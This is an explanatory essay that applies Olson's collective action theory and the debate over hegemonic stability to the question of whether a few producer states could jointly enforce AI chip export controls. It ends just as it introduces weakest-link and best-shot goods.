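# Privileged groups, hegemonic stability and the enforcement of AI chip restrictions by a few producer states

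## What did Olson say stops groups from acting, and which groups escape?

An AI chip is a processor built for the vast numbers of parallel calculations used to train and run AI models. An export control is a law that bars companies from selling a product abroad without a government licence. Governments could use export controls on AI chips to enforce restrictions on AI, by cutting off the supply to whoever breaks the rules. Five states (the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea) control most of the supply chain for advanced AI chips. Many economists and political scientists hold that small groups cooperate more easily than large ones, so these five might be able to keep up such a restriction, but each might instead leave the burden to the others.

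David Hume observed in 1739–40 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand neighbours cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*). The American economist Mancur Olson turned this observation into a general theory in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which set out to explain why people who share an interest so often fail to act on it, and which groups are the exceptions.

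### Why a shared interest is not enough

Olson starts with the collective good, a benefit that a group cannot feasibly keep from any of its members once one of them has it, so members enjoy it whether or not they helped to pay for it. Whether a good is collective depends on the group. A parade is a collective good for people whose windows overlook the route, but a private good for people who can see it only by buying a seat in the stands. Any goal that a group shares becomes a collective good for that group once somebody achieves it. If several states fear what a rival would do with advanced AI, then cutting off the rival's chips is a collective good for them, and a state that gave up no sales enjoys it as much as one that gave up billions.

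Free riding means enjoying such a good while leaving others to provide it. A farmer who wants a tariff on imported grain gets the higher price whether or not he pays dues to the farm lobby, and his dues alone will hardly decide whether the tariff passes, so he keeps his money. Every other farmer can reason the same way, and the lobby gets nothing even if all of them want the tariff.

Olson did not think a sensible farmer would keep paying for fear that others would stop if he did. He pointed to competitive markets, where each firm can foresee that the price will fall if all firms expand output, yet they all expand because no one notices or reacts to what a single small firm does. He also did not think loyalty or ideology would make people contribute enough. Patriotism is about as strong a motive as organisations can call on, yet no major state in modern history has funded itself through voluntary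 contributions instead of taxes. The political theorist Russell Hardin later noted in *The Back of the Invisible Hand*, the opening chapter of his book *Collective Action* (1982), that American environmentalists spent less on their cause in a year than 25,000 two-pack-a-day smokers spent on cigarettes.

The argument so far concerns large groups. Olson used some simple algebra to analyze small ones. Let T be the level at which the group obtains the good, and C the total cost, which rises with T. Let S_g be the "size" of the group, which depends on both the number of members and how much each values a unit of the good. The gain to the whole group is then V_g = S_g × T. Member i gains V_i, which is a fraction F_i = V_i / V_g of the total. If member i pays the entire cost, its advantage is A_i = V_i − C.

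Paying alone makes sense when A_i is positive, that is, when V_i > C. Dividing both sides by V_g gives the condition as Olson wrote it:

F_i > C / V_g

A member has reason to supply the good alone when its share of the group's total gain is larger than the ratio of the good's cost to that total. If the good costs a tenth of what it is worth to the whole group, any member that gets more than a tenth of the benefit has reason to supply it. Olson claimed only a "presumption" that the good would then be supplied, since bargaining and strategy can interfere.

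The same reasoning applies to firms that would all like a higher price. The higher price is the collective good, and each firm contributes to it by cutting its own output. A firm with a quarter of the industry's sales begins to do so when a 1 per cent cut in the industry's output raises the price by 4 per cent or more. With a thousand equal firms, a 1 per cent cut would have to raise the price by 1,000 per cent before any of them did. Export controls also work by having producers give up sales, so this case is closer to chip restrictions than it may seem.

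Wikisum's *Olson*, from an archive of old graduate-student notes, briefly defines the three kinds of group that this condition separates. In a privileged group, at least one member gains enough to supply the good even if it bears the whole cost. In an intermediate group, no member would supply the good alone, but members notice whether each of them contributes, so supply depends on coordination. A latent group is so large that no one notices whether a given member contributes. Olson thought latent groups do not act without some further device.

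He called that device a selective incentive, meaning a reward or penalty that each member receives depending on whether they contributed. Olson (2008) lists several in *collective action*, a dictionary entry summarising the theory. Labour unions make membership a condition of employment and post pickets during strikes. American farm organisations get most of their members by deducting dues from the rebates that farm cooperatives pay. Associations of doctors and lawyers offer journals, referrals and insurance. Taxes serve the same purpose for states. In small groups, social pressure may be enough.

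According to the student notes in Wikisum's *Hardin*, however, Hardin objected that selective incentives explain how a group survives but not how it forms, because a union has to exist before it can bar non-members from a workplace. Somebody must also provide the rewards and punishments, and members can leave that work to one another too.

### Five states and one good

Whether a group acts depends heavily on how the gain is divided among its members. Suppose five states all benefit if a rival goes without advanced chips. Keeping chips from the rival costs 30 and is worth 100 to the five together. Assume for now that any state, or any combination of states, can do this by paying the 30.

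In the first case, state 1 gains 45, state 2 gains 20, state 3 gains 15, and states 4 and 5 gain 10 each. State 1 meets Olson's condition because its share of the group's gain is 45 per cent, while the cost is only 30 per cent of that gain. It can bear the full cost of 30 alone and still come out 15 ahead. No other state meets the condition, but one is enough to make the group privileged.

In the second case the total is the same but the split is more even: 25, 25, 20, 15 and 15. No state's share reaches 30, so any state that paid the whole cost alone would lose. But if states 1 and 2 split the cost and pay 15 each, both end up 10 ahead.

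| State | Gain, uneven split | Net gain if state 1 pays 30 | Gain, flatter split | Net gain if states 1 and 2 pay 15 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 15 | 25 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 25 | 10 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 100 | 70 |

The flatter split makes an intermediate group, which has more than one stable outcome. If state 2 is sure that state 1 will pay 15 and nobody else will pay anything, it does best to pay the other 15, since otherwise it gets nothing. If every state expects the others to pay nothing, each does best to pay nothing too, and the group goes without the good, although it is worth more than three times its cost. Any two states would gain by covering the cost together, except states 4 and 5, which would only break even. State 2 may therefore hold back in the hope that another state steps in, and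 state 3, which gets 20 for nothing when states 1 and 2 pay, has good reason to look reluctant. Talking helps here, as it cannot in a latent group, because five governments can see who has paid and make their own payments conditional on that.

### Too little of the good, and the largest member pays

A privileged group gets the good, though usually less of it than its members would want if they decided together. A member that pays alone keeps buying more of the good until its own share of the group's extra gain falls to the extra cost, where F_i × dV_g/dT = dC/dT. The group as a whole does best where its full extra gain equals the extra cost, dV_g/dT = dC/dT. Because the member's share, F_i, is less than one, it stops buying before the group reaches that point.

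Under the uneven split, suppose state 1 could spend a further 20 on tightening the controls, say by policing resellers, and that this would add 40 to the group's gain. State 1 would receive 45 per cent of the 40, which is 18, so it would decline, and the five states together would miss out on a net gain of 20. The smaller states would not spend the 20 either, since the most any of them would get is 8.

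Olson identified one arrangement that avoids the waste, in which members share the cost of each extra unit in the same proportion as they share its benefit. State 1 would then pay 9 of the 20 and receive 18, state 2 would pay 4 and receive 8, and the other three would also pay in proportion to their benefits, so all five would agree to the tighter controls. He illustrated the opposite with a farm tenant who supplies all the labour and fertiliser but keeps only part of the crop. The tenant stops adding fertiliser when his share of the extra harvest no longer covers its cost, even though he and the landlord together would gain from more.

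In the uneven split, state 1 gets 45 per cent of the benefit but bears the whole cost. State 2 values the good less than half as much, yet ends up better off, with 20 against state 1's 15. Olson called this a "surprising tendency for the 'exploitation' of the great by the small", and said he meant no moral judgement by "exploitation". The tendency arises because the good is collective. Once the member with the largest interest has bought as much as it wants, everyone else already has more than they would have bought for themselves.

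Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, doubted that a large member such as state 1 could gain much by threatening to stop contributing unless the others contribute. A large member hurts itself by withdrawing, because it values the good so highly, and it could extract only a small sum from a small member. In the example, state 1 would lose 15 by carrying out the threat, as the other four can work out, and state 4 would never contribute more than 10. A formal treaty may weaken the large member's position further, because by signing it the large member gives up its best threat, which is to leave the others undefended.

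Olson and Zeckhauser applied the argument to military alliances, where the collective good is deterrence of a common enemy. In their model, each country spends on defence until the value it places on one more unit equals the cost of that unit. An efficient alliance would spend more, until the combined value that all members place on one more unit equals its cost. If two allies differ only in that one is twice the size of the other, and the larger spends exactly twice as much, both enjoy the same total defence but the larger values an additional unit twice as highly. Either the larger then wants to spend more or the smaller wants to spend less, so the larger ends up spending more than twice as much. Size here stands for how much a country values the good, so of two countries with equal incomes, the one that fears the enemy more bears a share of the cost larger than its share of the benefits.

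They tested this on NATO, the Western military alliance, with figures for 1964. If the model was right, members with larger economies should have spent a larger percentage of national income on defence. The United States spent 9.0 per cent of its gross national product, Britain 7.0, Denmark 3.3 and Luxembourg 1.7. Across the 14 members, the rank correlation between economic size and the percentage spent was .490, which was significant at the 5 per cent level. The United States had about 60 per cent of the members' combined product and accounted for about 71 per cent of their defence spending.

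The correlation is less robust than that sounds, because it covers a single year and 14 countries. Without the United States it falls to about .36, which would no longer pass the test. Much of the remaining scatter comes from Portugal, which had the second-smallest economy and the second-highest rate of spending, 7.7 per cent. Without Portugal, but with the United States included, the correlation rises to about .73. Olson and Zeckhauser had reason to expect Portugal to be an outlier. It was raising troops to put down the independence movement in Angola, and they noted that forces which serve a country's own purposes weaken the tendency to free ride, since the country would want those forces anyway. They drew the odd conclusion that an alliance whose members distrust one another may end up with larger forces. They also made an exception for all-out war, when countries may keep up their own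 effort however much their allies add, as Britain did while the United States mobilised between 1941 and 1944.

Later economists built the point about private purposes into the theory. Sandler (1993), in *The Economic Theory of Alliances*, surveyed a quarter-century of this work and compared two models. One treats defence as a pure public good, as the 1966 article mostly did. In the other, the joint product model, the same spending can yield both shared deterrence and benefits that the spender keeps for itself. On the joint product model, the link between size and effort should fade whenever members arm mainly for their own reasons, so a strong or weak correlation in any one year settles little. Likewise, a government that also wants chip export controls for some domestic reason should need less persuading to keep them than one that sees in them only lost sales.

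### Whether small numbers are what matters

The discussion so far has not separated a group's size from whether one member gains enough to pay for the good alone. According to the notes in Wikisum's *Hardin*, the main objection in Hardin's 1982 book was that Olson confused the two. Olson classified groups as privileged or latent by their logic and as small or large by their numbers, then wrote as though the two classifications matched. For Hardin, the number that matters is k, the size of the smallest subgroup that would gain by supplying the good even if everyone else rode free. Both example groups have five members, but k is 1 in the uneven group and 2 in the flatter one.

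Hardin seems right about the logic. The number of members does not appear in F_i > C / V_g. Suppose a sixth state joins the uneven group and gains 10 without paying. The group's total gain rises to 110 and state 1's fraction falls from 45 to about 41 per cent, but state 1 still gains 45 at a cost of 30, so it still pays. It would do so even if a hundred more such states joined. A group of two, however, can fail. If the good costs 60 and each member gains 50, neither will pay alone.

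Olson wrote that the good is most likely to appear in small groups whose members differ greatly in size or interest, which is close to saying that k matters. He also argued that each member of a small group has a large share simply because there are few to share with. That is true up to a point, since the largest share in a group of n members is at least 1/n. If the good is worth more than n times its cost, at least one member's share must be worth more than the whole cost, however the gain is split. For five states, the good would have to be worth more than five times its cost to guarantee this. In the example it is worth only about three and a third times its cost, so whether any state is willing to pay depends on the split.

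Esteban and Ray's *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001) raises a different challenge by questioning whether small groups have an advantage over large ones when the groups compete. In its model, several groups each push for their preferred outcome, and a group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. The prize may be public, so that each member's benefit is the same whatever the group's size, or private, so that the members have to divide it, or a mixture of the two. The new element is that an extra hour or dollar is a greater burden to someone who has already given many.

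This helps large groups because they can spread the effort more thinly. Suppose each person's burden is the square of the hours they give. If 10 people supply 100 hours, each gives 10 hours and bears a burden of 100. If 100 people supply the same total, each gives one hour and bears a burden of 1. Members of the larger group give less each, as Olson said, but the total can still be higher. Esteban and Ray proved that when the burden rises at least as steeply as in this example, larger groups have a better chance of winning even if the prize is wholly private. When it rises less steeply, the same holds if enough of the prize is public. Larger groups are certain to do worse only when the burden per unit of effort is constant and the prize is wholly private.

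Their result has limits that matter for a handful of states. It concerns the chance of winning, and where the prize is wholly private, members of larger groups still end up with less per head. The model also excludes, in a footnote, members who would be willing to supply the whole effort themselves, so it does not cover privileged groups. But the way costs rise still matters. If giving up a little trade does each producer little harm and giving up a lot is ruinous, a restriction that spreads the loss over more producers may hold better than one that rests on a single state. Congleton (2015), in *The Logic of Collective Action and beyond*, adds that politics, technology and culture, along with economics and numbers, determine how many groups in a society are privileged and how many are latent.

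Members of a small group can see who contributes, and they can bargain easily. In the flatter example, those advantages may be enough. But a small group may still have no member that would pay for the good alone, and even with such a member it stops short of the best level. Small numbers also do little to solve a problem the example assumed away, that paying may not be enough to produce the good.

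Olson separated inclusive collective goods from exclusive ones. Deterrence is inclusive because an ally that pays nothing takes little or nothing away from those that pay. A cartel's higher price is exclusive because buyers will take only so much at that price, so members lose whatever sales an outsider makes. A single firm that stays out and can expand its output may capture the entire gain. A cartel therefore usually needs every firm to join, and each member can demand a large reward for staying in, which makes agreement harder even among very few firms. Olson allowed an exception when the holdout's costs rise so steeply that it cannot expand much.

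Denying chips to a rival has features of both inclusive and exclusive goods. The safety it brings is inclusive, but another producer can take the sales that the controls give up. That producer earns the money and also delivers the chips that the others were withholding. State 1 may be willing to spend its 30 and still gain no safety if state 4 keeps selling. Whether state 4 can supply those chips depends on which part of a chip each state makes.

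## Does cooperation among states need one dominant state?

In the uneven example, State 1 pays for everyone because its own gain exceeds the cost. Scholars of international politics have long asked whether cooperation among states depends on having such a state. They call it a hegemon, meaning a state powerful enough to supply international order itself or to make others share the cost. For about two decades after 1973, American political scientists argued over a theory that cooperation does depend on a hegemon. If the theory is right, five chip producers could keep up a restriction only as long as the United States paid for it or forced the others to pay.

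### Kindleberger's account of the Depression

The theory began with the American economist Charles Kindleberger, who tried to explain in *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973) why the slump that started in 1929 was so deep and long. In a slump, each country is tempted to keep out foreign goods and stop lending abroad, which makes things worse for other countries. Kindleberger thought that a leading country could stop this. *A Really Big Question* (Cohen 2008), a chapter on the history of the debate, lists three things he wanted a leader to do: keep its own market relatively open to imports, continue making long-term loans when business is bad, and supply short-term money in a crisis. All three can be expensive, since the imports compete with the leader's own producers and borrowers may not repay.

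Britain played this part in the late nineteenth century, and the United States played it after 1945. Between the wars no country did. Britain no longer had the means, and a 1973 review of Kindleberger's book in Kirkus Reviews describes it as preoccupied by the early 1930s with the value of the pound and jobs at home. The United States had the means but put its domestic interests first. According to Morrison's *The London Monetary and Economic Conference of 1933*, it had another chance to take over at a world economic conference that year and decided against it. Kindleberger concluded that a stable world economy needs "a stabilizer, one stabilizer".

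In Olson's terms, a stable world economy is a collective good. A country that shuts out imports still benefits if everyone else keeps trading and lending, so small and medium-sized countries are tempted to free ride. Webb and Krasner (1989) explain in *Hegemonic stability theory* that only a hegemon has both the power and the motive to keep the system going alone. A world with a hegemon is therefore what Olson calls a privileged group.

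Cohen thinks Kindleberger got the idea more from experience than from theory. As a State Department official in 1947, Kindleberger had helped write the proposal behind the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme that rebuilt Western Europe, and had seen how much one state could do. The historical case, though, rests on only three observations, two stable periods with a leader and one disastrous period without. Other things also changed between those periods. Kindleberger (1988), in *The 1930s and the 1980s*, allowed that the world may have done better after 1945 because economists had learned more, and not only because the United States led.

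### Leaders that pay and leaders that collect

Kindleberger's hegemon bears more than its share of the burden and tolerates free riders. The political scientists Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner adopted his idea but doubted that a dominant state would be so generous. Gilpin argued in 1975 that every economic system rests on a political order, and in 1981 that powerful states build such orders to suit themselves. As other states grow stronger, they try to change the rules, and they keep trying as long as they gain more from the change than they give up for it. In a 1976 article, Krasner examined a century and a half of trade and concluded that trade is most likely to be open while a hegemon is rising.

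Scholars usually call Kindleberger's version benevolent and the other version coercive. The five states of the previous section show the difference. Under the uneven split, a benevolent state 1 pays the whole cost of 30 and ends up 15 ahead. If it instead demands 5 from each of the other four, and threatens any that refuse with a tariff that would cost them 8, all four will pay. State 1 then bears only 10 of the cost and ends up 35 ahead, while the others keep 15, 10, 5 and 5. They are worse off than when they rode free, but better off than with no controls at all. If state 1 demands 12 each from states 4 and 5 under threat of a tariff costing 15, they will still pay, but each will end up 2 worse off than if the controls had never existed.

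Small states should regret the decline of a benevolent hegemon but may have good reason to welcome the decline of a coercive one. Real hegemons are usually some of each. Krasner noted that after the Second World War the United States accepted departures from open trade by Western Europe and Japan because it wanted to keep them on its side against the Soviet Union. American governments have since pressed allies hard to restrict chip sales to China.

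Webb and Krasner found a deeper difference between Kindleberger, who assumed that all countries want the good and merely fail to provide it, and Gilpin and Krasner, who gave more weight to security. Open trade may make every country richer, but some will gain more than others, and a state may turn down a profitable arrangement if it strengthens a dangerous rival. Chip controls are an extreme case, because the producers give up income to hold another state back. Whether denying chips is a collective good therefore depends on whether the five governments fear the same rival, and how much.

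### What happened when American power declined

In the mid-1970s Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner all believed that the United States was losing its dominance, and they expected the world economy to become less open and less stable. Robert Keohane, an American political scientist, tested this prediction in a 1980 paper that also gave hegemonic stability theory its name. He asked whether the loss of American power between 1967 and 1977 could explain why the international rules on oil, money and trade had all weakened. The theory fitted oil best, where the United States had lost the spare production that once let it make up for shortages, and it fitted trade worst.

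Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, argued that hegemonic stability theory could not explain why rules outlast the power that created them, sometimes for years, or why some institutions last longer than others in the same field. It also could not account for the nineteenth century, when Britain was supposedly the hegemon but international rules were far less extensive than in Keohane's own day. Historical research was also beginning to question whether Britain had been a hegemon in any meaningful sense. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, add that at the height of British power, states made a growing number of bilateral deals instead of adopting unconditional free trade. The United States also preferred bilateral deals in the 1930s, just after it had become the dominant industrial power.

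The prediction about the future did not come true either. By Webb and Krasner's count, the American share of the combined output of the industrial democracies fell from 57.7 per cent in 1953 to 40.4 per cent in 1970. Yet world trade kept growing faster than output, and cross-border finance grew dramatically. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it looks, because American decline more or less stopped around 1970. In 1986 the United States still had 39.8 per cent of that output, and its share of world trade had risen slightly, from 25.8 to 27.9 per cent. Cohen even says that the decline people were arguing about had hardly happened. Continued cooperation in the 1980s therefore doesn't show how states would behave without a hegemon. That question was better suited to theory, and the most damaging theoretical criticism came from another American political scientist, Duncan Snidal.

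### When two states can do the work of one

Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, argued that the benevolent and coercive versions of the theory both assume that whatever the hegemon supplies is a collective good. This is often untrue. Members of the World Trade Organization can keep a country out until it accepts their terms, as they did for years with China and Russia. Where states can exclude those that contribute nothing, free riding is much less of a problem and a hegemon is less necessary.

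Hegemonic stability theory also assumes that states cannot act together, so no one provides a collective good unless one state is large enough to provide it alone. Snidal thought this assumption was probably false, even for goods that really are collective. He replaced it with the k-group, the smallest subgroup for which providing the good is worthwhile, an idea Russell Hardin had already used against Olson. A hegemon is a k-group of one, and the theory mistakenly treats that as the only possible case.

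The flatter split of the five-state example has no hegemon, but states 1 and 2 both gain by sharing the cost, so k is 2. This arrangement is also stable in a way that a larger one might not be. If state 1 stops paying, state 2 will not continue alone, so state 1 would save 15 and lose 25. Neither can free ride on the other, although the remaining three states still free ride on both.

Snidal's most surprising claim was that a hegemon's decline may leave the group better off, with the costs more fairly shared. The example with the uneven split can show how. State 1 pays the whole 30 but will not spend the further 20 that would add 40 to the group's gain. If all five states were asked to share the full cost of 50 in proportion to their gains, state 2 would end up with 18, but it already gets 20 by doing nothing. States 3, 4 and 5 would also lose by joining, so none of the four will agree as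 long as state 1 pays on its own.

If state 1 loses ground until the five have the flatter split, no state will pay for the controls by itself any more. All five do better than they did under the hegemon if they accept the plan, but they may end up with no controls at all if they refuse it.

| State | Net gain when state 1 pays 30 alone (uneven split) | Net gain after state 1's decline, when all five share the full cost of 50 (flatter split) |
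|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 22.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 18 |
| 4 | 10 | 13.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 13.5 |
| Total | 70 | 90 |

The improvement comes from the bargain, and the decline only gives the smaller states a reason to strike one. The uneven five could also have reached a total of 90 by agreeing to share just the extra 20, as Olson suggested. The flatter five could fail to agree and get nothing. States 4 and 5 may hold out, since the other three gain 98 from the full programme and could pay for it without them. Snidal was right to say only that decline *may* improve matters, because the group gains a chance of a better outcome but loses the certainty that someone will pay.

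In *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, Hovi and Rasch (1986) agreed with Snidal that cooperation can survive a hegemon's decline, but thought he had defended the point badly. They built a different model to support it and found that even the hegemon may gain from its own decline. For example, suppose the controls cost 30, and state 1 gains 32 from them while state 2 gains 23. State 1 pays the full cost and keeps only 2. If state 1's gain then slips to 28 and state 2's rises to 27, state 1 would lose 2 by paying alone, and state 2 knows it. If they split the cost, state 1 keeps 13, but state 2's net gain falls from 23 to 12, so a hegemon's closest partner may be reluctant to admit that the hegemon needs help.

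Some scholars think a group of leading powers has taken over from a hegemon. The original theorists had doubted that the United States, Western Europe and Japan could keep the world economy open together. Bailin (2001), in *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, argues that a group of great powers has filled the American role since the mid-1970s. But the United States was by far the largest economy throughout, so it is hard to tell whether the group replaced a hegemon or helped one.

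### Cooperation that outlasts its founder

Snidal showed that a few states could gain by cooperating, but not why they would trust each other to keep cooperating. Keohane addressed this question in *After Hegemony* (1984). According to his later summary, *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible* (Keohane 2016), he accepted that the United States had lost the ability to make and enforce the rules, and thought it would become less willing to invest in leadership, but argued that cooperation could continue.

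Part of the reason is that governments deal with each other again and again. In the flatter example, states 1 and 2 each pay 15 a year and keep 10. Suppose controls that are already in place go on working for a year after one state secretly stops paying. That state keeps 25 in the year when it cheats. Then the other state notices and stops too, and both get nothing from then on. Whether cheating pays depends on how much the government cares about the future. Let δ stand for the value today of one unit of gain due next year. Staying honest is worth 10 + 10δ + 10δ² and so on, which adds up to 10 / (1 − δ). Cheating is worth 25. Honesty pays when

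10 / (1 − δ) ≥ 25, that is, when δ ≥ 0.6

A government will keep its word if it values next year's gains at 60 per cent or more of this year's. If it expects to lose an election in the spring, it may value those future gains less and break its word.

The speed of discovery also matters. If the other state takes two years to notice, the cheat collects 25 twice, and honesty is the better choice only when δ is at least about 0.77. Keohane turned to institutions to address problems like this. He used the word "regime" for the principles, rules and procedures around which governments' expectations converge in an area such as trade. In his 1982 article he compared regimes to contracts between parties with long-term plans, and warned against thinking of them as weak world governments. No one enforces them automatically, and governments often bend or renegotiate the rules. Regimes are useful because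 they make bargaining easier and reduce uncertainty. Governments know what the others have promised and have somewhere to take their complaints. Keohane criticized hegemonic stability theory for looking only at the supply of regimes and treating the demand for them as fixed.

Regimes can also outlast the power that founded them. In *The lack of a Big Bully*, van Ham (1992) describes an argument that Keohane developed with Joseph Nye. A hegemon sets up organisations to serve its own interests, but over time some of them become more or less independent of it and may even begin to work against it. The hegemon stays anyway, because its interests have become entangled with those of the other members and because it probably couldn't build a replacement.

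But Keohane's account still begins with a hegemon. Setting up an institution also takes collective action, and Stone and colleagues point out that, in his account, hegemons had done it. Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, noted that even the title of his book is *After Hegemony*. Keohane's argument therefore gives much stronger support for cooperation among five states that inherit an arrangement than among five that have to create one.

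### Gowa's defence of the theory

Joanne Gowa, also an American political scientist, thought the critics had gone too far in attacking the assumptions that a hegemon wants free trade, that free trade is a collective good, and that only a privileged group can supply it. She partly defended all three, but made a different criticism of the theory.

John Conybeare argued that a hegemon would prefer to exploit its size. A country that buys a large part of the world's exports can tax them and so force foreign sellers to lower their prices. Gowa replied that a hegemon concerned with the long run might forgo such a tariff, much as a dominant firm may keep its prices low to avoid attracting competitors. The income it gives up may also be small. She cites an estimate by the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey that Britain gave up at most 4 per cent of national income by choosing free trade over the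 most profitable tariff. Douglas Irwin later put the loss at about 0.5 per cent in the very short run, and found that Britain gained if its example led other countries to cut their own tariffs.

Gowa accepted that free trade is excludable, since a country can raise tariffs against a partner that cheats. But exclusion works only if the country can tell who has cheated and is willing to accept the resulting dispute. Governments know more about their own evasions than about anyone else's, and each government's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. These obstacles exist whether or not free trade is a collective good in the textbook sense. Export control agreements face them too, because a government can see its own licences but may have to guess what its partners let through.

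The same difficulties led her to doubt that small groups do as well as Snidal suggested. Economists have long known that even a handful of firms may fail to maintain an agreed price, because each can discount secretly and blame a poor year on weak demand. A record of good behaviour doesn't solve this. Gowa warned that a government known to trust its partners because of their past conduct invites them to cheat. Her objection is strongest against the claim that small numbers are enough, but Snidal and Keohane had claimed only that small groups can succeed. The condition δ ≥ 0.6 already allows for failure where governments are short-sighted or cheating is hard to see.

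Gowa thought the real flaw in hegemonic stability theory was that it ignored the politics of trade between states that may one day fight. Trade lets a country get goods more cheaply than it could make them, which frees workers and money for other uses, including its armed forces. Trade therefore makes a partner stronger, which helps a country if the partner is an ally and harms it if the partner is a rival. Private companies have no reason to consider these effects when they decide what to sell and to whom, so governments have a reason to step in. Alliances make it easier for governments to do this, because members benefit when one of them grows stronger and suffer when a common enemy does.

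In principle, two rivals could trade on terms that kept the balance of power between them unchanged. Gowa considered this unlikely in practice, since each would have to know how much the other valued every concession and both would have to agree on how to measure it. Her argument implies that allies have a reason to restrict sales to a rival even when every sale is profitable, and that they will disagree about the restriction to the extent that they disagree about the threat.

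### Why a strong leader may have fewer followers

Most of this argument had joined two theories that didn't quite fit together. Olson's theory concerned a single decision about a collective good, while the theory of repeated play concerned promises between pairs of players, usually without a collective good. Stone and colleagues combined them in one model with states of different sizes.

In each round, the largest state chooses the members of a coalition and sets the level of effort, a, that it demands from each. A member of size w adds w × a^b to the collective good and loses a^c itself, where b is between 0 and 1 and c is greater than 1. The same effort therefore takes the same amount from every member, but larger members produce more. Every state enjoys the whole good. The model excludes privileged groups by design, since no state gains enough from its own effort to act alone. If a member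 fails to contribute, the whole coalition stops producing for T rounds and then starts again.

A coalition member has to be large enough for its own contribution to make a noticeable difference to what it gets back. A smaller state gives up more than it gains by contributing, so it does better to shirk, even if it is punished afterward. The more effort the leader demands, the larger a state must be before it will join, so a coalition can demand a lot of its members or have many of them, but usually not both.

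The leader must also be willing to carry out its threat. Instead of stopping production, which hurts everyone, it could let the shirker go and carry on with the rest. It prefers to stop only if the missing member is worth enough to it. For a member of size w, this means that

w ≥ (1 − δ^T) × (C + w_h − a^(c−b))

Here w_h is the leader's size and C is the combined size of the other members. The left side reflects what the leader loses by letting the shirker go permanently, and the right side reflects what it loses by halting for T rounds. A larger leader loses more when the good disappears, so the right side grows with its size. If δ is 0.9, T is 2, C is 2 and a^(c−b) is 1.5, a leader of size 0.8 can credibly threaten any member of size 0.25 or more, while a leader of size 1 can threaten only those of size 0.29 or more. States below the threshold free ride because they know they are too small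 to be worth punishing.

Olson and Zeckhauser had suspected in 1966 that a large ally could not use this threat well. The model turns that suspicion into a prediction about how many states will cooperate. Stone and colleagues simulated 25 types of international system, drawing 2,000 random systems of each type and trying 50 sizes of leader in each. Where small states were common, moving from the smallest leader to the largest raised the effort demanded from 1.80 to 2.86 but cut the combined size of the coalition from 0.88 to 0.64, out of a possible 2. Where there were fewer and more equal states, the coalition was larger throughout and shrank less, from 1.25 to 1.09. They concluded that cooperation becomes easier after a hegemon declines, so scholars should have been trying to explain how states cooperate while the hegemon is strong, not how they cooperate after its decline.

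A strong leader can get around the problem by spending resources to exclude states that don't contribute, in which case every state in the model joins. It can also set up an institution that shortens the time between an offence and the response, which makes shirking less attractive and lets smaller states stay in. Larger leaders have more reason to do both because they lose more from free riders.

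A leader that wants the good badly enough to make a large sacrifice for it also faces less doubt about its threats. Stone and colleagues compare two American attempts to organise sanctions against the Soviet Union. After the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States stopped its own grain sales, which was politically damaging, and had some success in getting allies to join. After the crackdown in Poland in 1981, it refused to stop them again. It instead threatened to punish European subsidiaries of American companies, and backed down when the Europeans defied it. Two cases can't establish much, and President Carter may have stopped the grain sales because he wanted a strong response, but the comparison suggests considering what a leader has given up when judging whether to believe its threats.

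The main result applies less clearly to five chip producers, because it depends heavily on the rule that every member makes the same effort. Stone and colleagues justify the rule by pointing out that most treaties set contributions by formula, as when all members cut tariffs by the same percentage. They also admit that if the leader could set a separate quota for each country, the best arrangement would include every state. Separate quotas for 150 countries would take too much bargaining, but among five producers the leader can negotiate with each government individually and ask less of a small producer than of a large one, an advantage of small groups that Olson's formula doesn't capture.

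### When a few states can replace a hegemon

These arguments suggest five conditions, which one can check against a particular case.

1. **Some subgroup gains more than the whole cost.** Estimate what each state gains from the good and look for the smallest set of states that could pay for all of it and still come out ahead. If that set is a single state, the group depends on a hegemon. If there is no such set, the group needs a selective incentive. The states in the set must also agree on what they want. An ally that regards the rival mainly as a customer may gain nothing, however much its partners say it should.

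2. **Each paying member loses more by stopping than it saves.** In the flatter example this is true for states 1 and 2 when they pay alone. It stops being true once enough others are paying that the good would survive without one of them. The sign to look for is a state that delays because it expects the rest to go ahead anyway.

3. **Members discover cheating before it has paid off.** Work out what a state earns in the time it takes others to notice, and compare that with what it would lose afterwards. If sales are secret or licences confidential, δ has to be high, and a government that discounts the future heavily will cheat.

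4. **Someone can punish a cheat without hurting itself more than it can bear.** Stopping the whole arrangement is a weak threat when a large member needs the good most. Withholding something else that the cheat wants is a stronger one. Past cases in which a state paid a real price to punish an ally count for more here than its declarations.

5. **Those who don't join cannot undo the good.** If a state outside the paying group can supply what the others withhold, the group needs that state as a member, however little it gains. Snidal's k-group then has to include every state that could fill the gap.

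## Which steps of AI chip production can one state block alone?

No country makes an AI chip from start to finish. American companies design most AI chips, a Taiwanese company prints the circuits with Dutch machines on wafers that often come from Japan, and South Korean companies supply most of the memory. Only one country sells some of these inputs, and its government can block the sale alone. Several countries sell the others, so a buyer refused in one country can order from another. Whether one unwilling state can undo a restriction therefore depends on which input it supplies.

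### Sums, weakest links and best shots

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that collective goods differ in how members' efforts combine. Economists had usually assumed that efforts add up, so that the amount everyone enjoys, X, is the sum of each member i's contribution, x_i. Hirshleifer called this the summation case and described two others.

For a weakest-link good, X is the smallest contribution. If each farmer on a low island maintains the sea wall along his own land, the water comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the others have built. For a best-shot good, X is the largest contribution. If several laboratories look for the same vaccine, only one needs to find it.

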